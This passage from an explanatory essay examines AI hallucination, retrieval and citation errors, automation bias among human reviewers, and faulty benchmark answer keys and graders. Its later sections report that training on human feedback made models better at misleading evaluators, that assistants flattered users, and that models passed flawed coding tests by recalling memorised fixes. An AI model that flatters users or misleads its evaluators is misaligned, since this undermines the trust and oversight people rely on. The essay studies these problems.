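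OpenAI took the opposite approach with a later claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. This protects other mathematicians from a faulty manuscript, but outsiders can't challenge the proof until it is public.

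## What web search and cited sources correct, and what they leave

Lean can check a proof against fixed axioms, but nothing similar exists for a birthday or a court ruling. For facts like these, the closest thing to an outside check is a source, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Web search works very well on short factual questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5 got about half of the SimpleQA questions right without tools, while its reasoning version got 95.1% right with web search. That score is close to the highest possible, since about 3% of the test's entries are probably faulty.

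Search also avoids the one-off bound, because a model can look up a fact that was not in its training data. But search adds several steps between the question and the answer, and each can go wrong.

### From question to citation

This method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program finds documents and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those passages.

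A search query can carry over a mistake from the user's question. Researchers at Stanford asked legal research tools why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 US Supreme Court decision that recognised a right to same-sex marriage. She was in the majority, but one tool replied that she had dissented because of her views on international copyright. Ginsburg did dissent in a copyright case in 2013, so the search may have found a real opinion that fitted the false premise.

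Next, the program chooses pages, and a page can match the query closely but be out of date, unreliable or a joke, like the April Fool's story about bees that Google's AI Overview repeated. In the Stanford study, one tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The databases still contain decades of opinions that apply the old test, and those opinions still match questions about abortion law.

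After a search, the model often receives only the passages that look most relevant, so it can miss an exception a few pages later. Sometimes it can't open the document at all. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and Fan and colleagues found that models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links their searches returned. The model may then have little more than a title and an abstract to go on.

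A model can add or change details when it summarises, even with the right passage in its input. In one of HalluHard's examples, an answer states that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists, but SimpleQA's designers required answers that don't change over time. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has tracked this kind of error since 2023 by having models summarise documents and looking for claims the documents don't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* extends the test to answering questions and describing data. The test supplies the source, so a bad search can't explain the failures.

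The last step, citation, can also go wrong. The model may attach a real page to the wrong sentence or give a link that doesn't work. A BBC/EBU toolkit on news answers also lists false statements about whether a source is available, and wrong attribution of syndicated stories. If a chatbot credits a news agency's report to a newspaper that reprinted it, a reader who spots an error will complain to the wrong newsroom.

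An early error, such as retrieving a court ruling that has been overturned, can survive every later step. Even if the system summarizes the ruling accurately and provides a working link to it, the answer is still bad legal advice.

### A test that opens the sources

HalluHard tests grounding on questions where the details matter. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research-paper questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

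To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each subject other than programming and picked five claims at random from each answer, giving up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. A judging program based on GPT-5-mini looked for each cited source and read its full text where necessary, including PDFs. It checked whether the source existed as described (reference grounding) and whether it fully supported the claim (content grounding). A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

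Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looked at whole answers. An answer counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls software or functions that don't exist. The table gives the hallucination rate without search, then with it, as a share of claims in the first three rows and of answers in the fourth.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
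| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus did slightly worse on programming. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that search didn't help either model there. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists both models at about 30% with search, which understates GPT-5.2's rate.

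Some of the claims counted as "hallucinated" are true but poorly supported, because the judge fails a reference for a wrong year and a claim for a single detail that goes beyond the source. The rates therefore don't show that three claims in ten were false. In the tests without search, the models also had the unusual task of citing specific documents from memory. Few human experts could do that reliably, and most would ask to look things up.

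### Real sources that don't support the claim

The two checks gave very different results on the research questions. The last column below uses the published rates to estimate how often a reference that passed the first check still didn't support the claim.

| | Reference failed | Content failed | Content failed despite a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 74% |
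| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 24% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 66% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 49% |

Web search removed about four-fifths of Opus's false references and two-thirds of its unsupported content. It removed more than three-quarters of GPT-5.2's false references but less than a third of its unsupported content. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would still accept an unsupported claim about a quarter of the time with Opus and half the time with GPT-5.2.

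Fan and colleagues suggest that unsupported content is much more common than false references because a paper's title appears all over the web, while its detailed findings are mostly found only in the paper.

They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopaedia pages while GPT cited more research papers, and they consider this a likely reason why GPT's sources supported its claims less well than Claude's. A research paper is normally the better authority, but an encyclopaedia page has the advantage that the model can open it.

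### False references in later turns

In law, research and medicine, the models hallucinated more as the conversation went on. A chatbot's input includes the whole conversation so far, so a reference it invents in its first answer is part of the input for its third.

Fan and colleagues gave research questions to seven models without search and counted how many false references from the first turn came back later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%) without reasoning and 12.5% with reasoning. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

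Most of the false references were never repeated, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also explain some of it, if they ask for finer details than the opening question did. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-ups that narrowed the task, for example from building a program to fixing one function.

Even a low rate of repetition can mislead a reader, because a paper that appears in two answers looks better established than one that appears in only one. Asking about the paper in a new conversation is a better check, because the earlier answer is no longer part of the input. Looking for the paper in a library catalogue is better still.

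### How much better research agents could do

HalluHard tested models from the second half of 2025, with search tools at default settings. An agent that downloads a paper, reads all of it and compares its draft with the text could avoid the problem with PDFs. Fan and colleagues expect more computing time and proper reading of the sources to reduce unsupported details. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing. The 30% rate therefore describes an ordinary chatbot with search at that time and doesn't establish a limit on what retrieval can do.

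Extra reasoning doesn't help every model, however. On legal cases without search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated on 46.2% of claims at its lowest reasoning setting and 44.8% at its highest. The number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073, so readers have nearly 50% more sources to check for claims that are hardly more reliable. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at its highest setting, though its medium setting did worse than its low one.

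### Answers about the news

HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult. A study by broadcasters examines how AI assistants answer questions about current events, which require recent sources. According to the Reuters Institute, cited by the EBU (2025), 7% of online news consumers get news from AI assistants, rising to 15% among those under 25.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

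They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. For instance, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. As in HalluHard, answers sometimes cited sources that did not support them.

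Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. If all four assistants gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The journalists were well placed to judge how the assistants used their own organisations' reporting. But news publishers also compete with these products for readers, and whether an answer lacks context is partly a matter of editorial taste. So the 20% figure is more useful than the 45% one for judging how often the facts are badly wrong.

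The results show some improvement since a BBC study earlier in 2025, although the BBC/EBU report warns against directly comparing all the broadcasters' combined results with that study. Both studies are also old for products that change so quickly, so the percentages may not hold for current versions.

### Legal research tools

Legal publishers can avoid bad web pages by searching their own collections of cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised linked citations free of hallucinations. That can be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real case, even if the case doesn't support the answer.

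In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford ran a preregistered test of such tools, published as *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put more than 200 questions, some with false premises like the one about Ginsburg, to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database, so the databases reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them.

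These results are for 2024 products, but HalluHard has since reused 200 of the Stanford questions, adding 50 based on bar exams to make a set of 250 legal questions. On a sample of these, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search each failed on about a third of their claims. That rate is similar to the worst Stanford result but not directly comparable, because the Stanford study scored whole answers, while HalluHard scores single claims, and an answer usually contains several. If a third of all claims fail independently, about 13% of five-claim answers will have no failures. That share would be higher if failures cluster in the same answers, as they do for reasoning steps.

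HalluHard's legal results concern general chatbots that search the open web, so they don't show how today's legal products would perform, but they suggest that better models haven't made the Stanford questions easy. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases, which an opponent can detect with one search. Detecting that a real case doesn't support the lawyer's claim takes longer, because somebody has to read the case.

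### Who checks the source

A citation makes a claim traceable, which Rowe requires of an accountable source. It also lets a speaker pass a challenge on to the cited source, as MacFarlane allows. If ChatGPT had linked its expansion of "PGGB" to a web page, the grant writer could have opened the page and checked whether the phrase was there.

But a challenge to a chatbot's claim can be passed on to the cited source only if that source made the claim. When a chatbot cites the BBC for something the BBC never reported, the BBC cannot justify or withdraw the claim, though its reputation may well suffer. No person made the claim, and the link makes that harder to notice.

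Checking an answer against its cited sources takes time. To test HalluHard's judging program, two postgraduate students extracted and checked the claims in ten answers to research questions, just over 120 in total. This took about an hour per answer because they had to understand the papers first. Few readers open the sources at all, and anyone who checked this carefully would lose most of the time saved by asking a chatbot.

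A deployer can do some of this checking before the reader sees the answer. The judging program's verdicts matched the two students' consensus on 97% of references, and the web searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, not counting the cost of running the model. At that price, deployers have little excuse for showing users references to works that don't exist.

Checking the content is harder. The program agreed with the students on 87.9% of claims, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. A deployer who relied on such a program would let some unsupported claims through and flag some supported ones. The deployer could still reduce the reader's work by showing the cited passage next to each claim. The grant writer would then have a paragraph to read instead of a whole paper, and less excuse for not reading it.

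## Why people accept wrong answers

Even if a chatbot shows the cited passage next to each claim, the reader still has to notice when the two don't match. People tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. Researchers call this automation bias, and they described it in aviation long before chatbots existed. Generated errors are especially easy to accept because, like invented references, they look correct. Checking also takes much longer than reading, as the two students in HalluHard found.

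### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's references are false and the errors are independent. A document with 40 references then has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false one ($1 - 0.98^{40}$). If a checker catches 80% of the false references, the rate falls to 0.4%, but the chance that at least one remains in the document is still about 15% ($1 - 0.996^{40}$). The checker would have to catch about 94% to get that chance below 5%. If false references cluster, as reasoning errors can, fewer documents will contain one.

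Each error also takes longer to find as errors become rarer. If 2% of references are false, a checker has to open 50 on average to find one. At five minutes each, that takes about four hours. At 0.2%, it takes about 42 hours, and few employers would pay for that.

People probably also pay less attention as errors become rarer, since a reader who has just opened 100 sound references has little reason to expect a bad one. The experimental evidence for this is indirect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

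When participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants didn't learn to prefer the reliable model. Their reliance tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. People who use a system that rarely errs will see little such evidence and may never find out about the errors they accept. But Jones and colleagues didn't compare, say, a 2% error rate with a 0.2% one, so it remains a reasonable guess that people become less vigilant when errors are rarer.

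### How often people follow wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

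In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone also got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8% right, while people with the chatbot got 31.5% right on the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, a drop of 14 points. If the chatbot affected answers only when people consulted it, its wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

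When the chatbot was right, accuracy rose to 71.0%. On average, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time got about 51% of these puzzles right, which is better than working alone. But people's confidence was 11.7 points higher with the chatbot, about twice the gain in accuracy, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who had received more wrong advice.

Attention helps people reject wrong answers, but it doesn't fully undo the effect of reading them. In a later experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles that came with wrong advice, while people with the same incentives and no chatbot solved 64.2%.

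These experiments record what people answered, so "surrender" is an inference about what they were thinking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and finds that nearly all studies measure reliance but few measure doubt directly. Someone may doubt an answer and use it anyway because checking is too much trouble, in which case an easier way to check would help more than another warning.

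A survey of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI at work, is consistent with the experiments (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). Campus Technology's *Study* (2025) reports that people with more confidence in AI tended to apply less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to apply more. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more followed more wrong advice. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments because it relies on people's own accounts of their effort. It also can't show whether trust reduces checking or whether people who rarely check, and so rarely see errors, come to trust AI more.

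### Long answers and confident readers

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can do this. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing, and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

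Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The main finding was that the models had useful information about their own reliability, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it. The researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong, and most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so experts using current models might be better at judging the answers.

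In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review, explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies tend to make them rely less on wrong ones. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims using AI explanations or retrieved text were overconfident when they were wrong. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people far more than a bare hint did, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

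Fluent, assured language could plausibly make automation bias worse, as many people suspect, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no studies that test this directly.

### Answers that express doubt

People trust an answer less when it expresses uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues had the models' answers include the words "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers were more confident when the wording was more certain. When the researchers kept only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

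However, the people who also had to answer the questions did no better. Most had no alternative to the model's answer, and when they did change it, their replacements were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up, ask a colleague or leave the question open, but not someone who has to answer at once from memory.

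Expressing doubt about a particular answer works better than a general warning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that first-person expressions of uncertainty reduce reliance on a model's answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail did help people detect errors in three kinds of task.

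*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, tested a more specific signal. Seventy-two physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. A traffic light like this will be green for an error that all three models share.

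### Whether experts resist better

Experts can compare the machine's answer with their own knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still misrated more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

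Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Physicians offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 14 points lower than those offered advice without errors. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

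Some studies of pathologists give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate isn't comparable with the 80% in Shaw and Nave's experiment, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) allows a closer comparison. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists harmfully adopted the error in 12 of those 120, or 10%. The model's developers ran the trial and used a strict definition of harm, but the result still counts against the idea that experts stop noticing errors when errors are rare. Pathologists have the slide in view, so checking the AI's diagnosis takes little more work than making their own.

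Cited passages can make experts more likely to accept an AI's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer. The results below cover the cases in which the physician had been right and the AI was wrong.

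| Physician's view of the passages | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| None supports the AI's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supports it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the passages at random, so a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. But even with the text in front of them and the relevant sentences highlighted, physicians sometimes took a passage about the right disease as proof of a wrong answer. Deployers should display cited passages, but they can't assume that readers will catch every mismatch between passage and answer.

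### Right advice that people reject

People also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases and rejected it in the other 61. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 17 cases. The physicians therefore missed more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, mainly because the AI was usually right. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

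*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without access scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians who had access either rejected good advice or didn't phrase their questions in a way that produced the model's best answer.

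Experiments with planted errors may also exaggerate how readily doctors copy AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

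A reviewer who became suspicious of everything would make some results worse by rejecting right answers. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers let through will push them to reject too much.

### What a human reviewer needs

Companies often promise to "keep a human in the loop", meaning a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Whether this works depends on the conditions of the review.

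Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that they can compare the two. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a suggestion, can reduce overreliance but takes more effort. Users also tend to like these designs less. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion, so the order may matter more in some tasks than in others.

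People also need time to reject wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, those who received wrong advice rejected it and found the right answer only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than usual. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Studies cited in *Is That Clear?* found that access to sources helps people reject wrong answers. Results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that reviewers should look beyond the passages the model selected and check whether a source establishes the claim or is only about the same subject.

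Reviewers need the power to reject an answer, too. Participants in these experiments could reject answers freely, so the results don't show what happens when reviewers can't. In an office, approving a document may take one click, while rejecting it means delaying a project and explaining why. Reviewers also need feedback, since Jones and colleagues' participants judged their advisers poorly without it. An employer could provide some by planting known errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

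Without these conditions, review becomes a formality. Checking 40 references at five minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer with 20 minutes can check four. Even if she catches every false reference among those four, the chance that the document still contains one falls only from 55% to 52%. Her signature makes the document look checked, although she hasn't checked the other 36 references.

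### What a checker can fairly answer for

It is unfair to ask people to check more than they can, given their knowledge, time, access to sources and authority to say no. The reviewer with 20 minutes is answerable for the four references she opened and for saying that she opened only four, while the manager who set the time limit is answerable for the other 36. If the manager can blame her for those too, her role is to take the blame for a system she barely controls.

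A checker who catches 80% of false references will still miss at least one in about 15% of these documents, so a surviving error doesn't prove that she was careless. How she checked is better evidence. She has much less excuse for accepting an invented paper than for failing to notice that a real paper doesn't quite support a technical claim outside her field.

Being unable to check an answer can excuse believing it, but not vouching for it to others. The grant writer had an easier task than most of these reviewers, because she could have searched for "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" in a minute or left the phrase out.

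## When the grader is wrong: answer keys, human raters and model judges

The researchers who planted errors in AI advice knew which answers were right. Developers usually have to rely on an answer key, a person's rating or another model's verdict, and all three contain mistakes. A grading mistake can do more damage than a wrong reply to one user, because developers use these grades to train models and to choose between them.

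### Errors in a mathematics answer key

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. A program compares each answer with the stored one and gives one point or none. When the test came out, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20.

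That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review before any new scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

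Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, though the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* originally reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main set and 38% on the hardest tier. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists the same model at 82% and 59% on the corrected problems. The two runs may have used different settings, so the correction may not explain the whole difference. But anyone who used the first figures to judge what AI could do in mathematics probably greatly underestimated it.

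One alternative is to grade without stored answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer set of 68 open problems for which models submit proofs in Lean. Epoch took 50 of the formal problem statements from a Google project and had AI write the other 18. It warns that these may contain errors, which Lean can't detect.

### Coding tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests in place of an answer key. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the software from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests and gets credit only if the fix passes all of them. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

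Some of the 500 problems were still unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

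The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, but in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's later release notes. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the problems or their official fixes from memory, so a model can pass a flawed test because it has seen the solution, even when a competent model that hasn't seen it would fail.

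An audit of failures can reveal tests that reject good code, but it mostly misses tests that accept bad code, because code that passes isn't in the audit.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks and urged developers not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the required feature, and one passed only code containing a bug that the software's developers later fixed.

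OpenAI then audited the new test too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

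The best model had passed 587 tasks (80.3%). Only 531 tasks were free of identified faults by the first count and 482 by the engineers' count, so the model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks, respectively. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. In other cases, models may have already known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

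OpenAI conducted both audits, and a company that competes on a benchmark benefits when its models' failures turn out to be caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice and cast doubt on high scores as well as low ones, and the LessWrong post had reported the same kinds of flaw months earlier. OpenAI's self-interest is therefore a good reason to want an outside check on the findings, but not to dismiss them.

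### What a 5% error rate does to a ranking

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. Model A answers 98% of questions correctly and model B 96%, and each is as accurate on those 50 as on the rest. Assume also that neither model's wrong answers ever match the key's.

| | Points on 950 sound questions | Points on 50 faulty ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 931 | 0 | 93.1% |
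| Model B | 912 | 0 | 91.2% |
| Model B, after learning 20 of the key's errors | 912 | 20 | 93.2% |

In the first two rows, the faulty key lowers both scores and shrinks the gap from 2 points to 1.9, but A still wins. This is roughly what happened with FrontierMath. The key's errors distort the record of A's mistakes much more than they distort the scores. A loses 69 points, 49 of them for correct answers, so a developer who studied A's "failures" would mostly be studying mistakes in the key. The image-recognition benchmark *ImageNet-Hard* has this problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of errors by the five most accurate models were on images with suspect labels.

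The third row shows that B can overtake A by learning just 20 of the key's wrong answers, even though its true accuracy is then at most 94.2%. A perfect model would score 95%, so a higher score would be evidence that a model had learned the key's mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that a few memorised labels can decide the ranking of models one point apart. Correcting a key can change a ranking even without memorisation, as happened in an audit of database-query tests cited in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026).

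Errors in an answer key also spread, because researchers build new benchmarks and training data from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which score another model's answers during training. On items with wrong labels, one leading reward model agreed with the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on those items or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. Either way, a language model trained on its scores could learn to give the same wrong answers.

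### How people's preferences become a training signal

Many requests have no single right answer to put in a key. Developers show people two replies, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. If $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of replies $a$ and $b$, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

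The developers then train the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised version, this multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose raters choose a flattering false reply over a correct one 60% of the time. The false reply's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds against the correct reply by about 58. A model that gave the two replies equally often before training will give the false one about 98% of the time afterward. Actual training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how a modest bias among raters can become a much stronger one in a model.

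Sharma, Tong and colleagues found evidence of such a bias in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In a large set of human preferences, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. People sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. The five AI assistants in the study also tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Müller and colleagues conclude that a chatbot that seems to accept a correction may only be deferring to the user.

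Confident wording affects raters too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters underestimated how many factual errors assertive replies contained. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, found that training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per answer, and after the training the rate at which they accepted incorrect answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

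Users' ratings can have the same effect in a finished product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably flattering. It said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

### Models that grade other models

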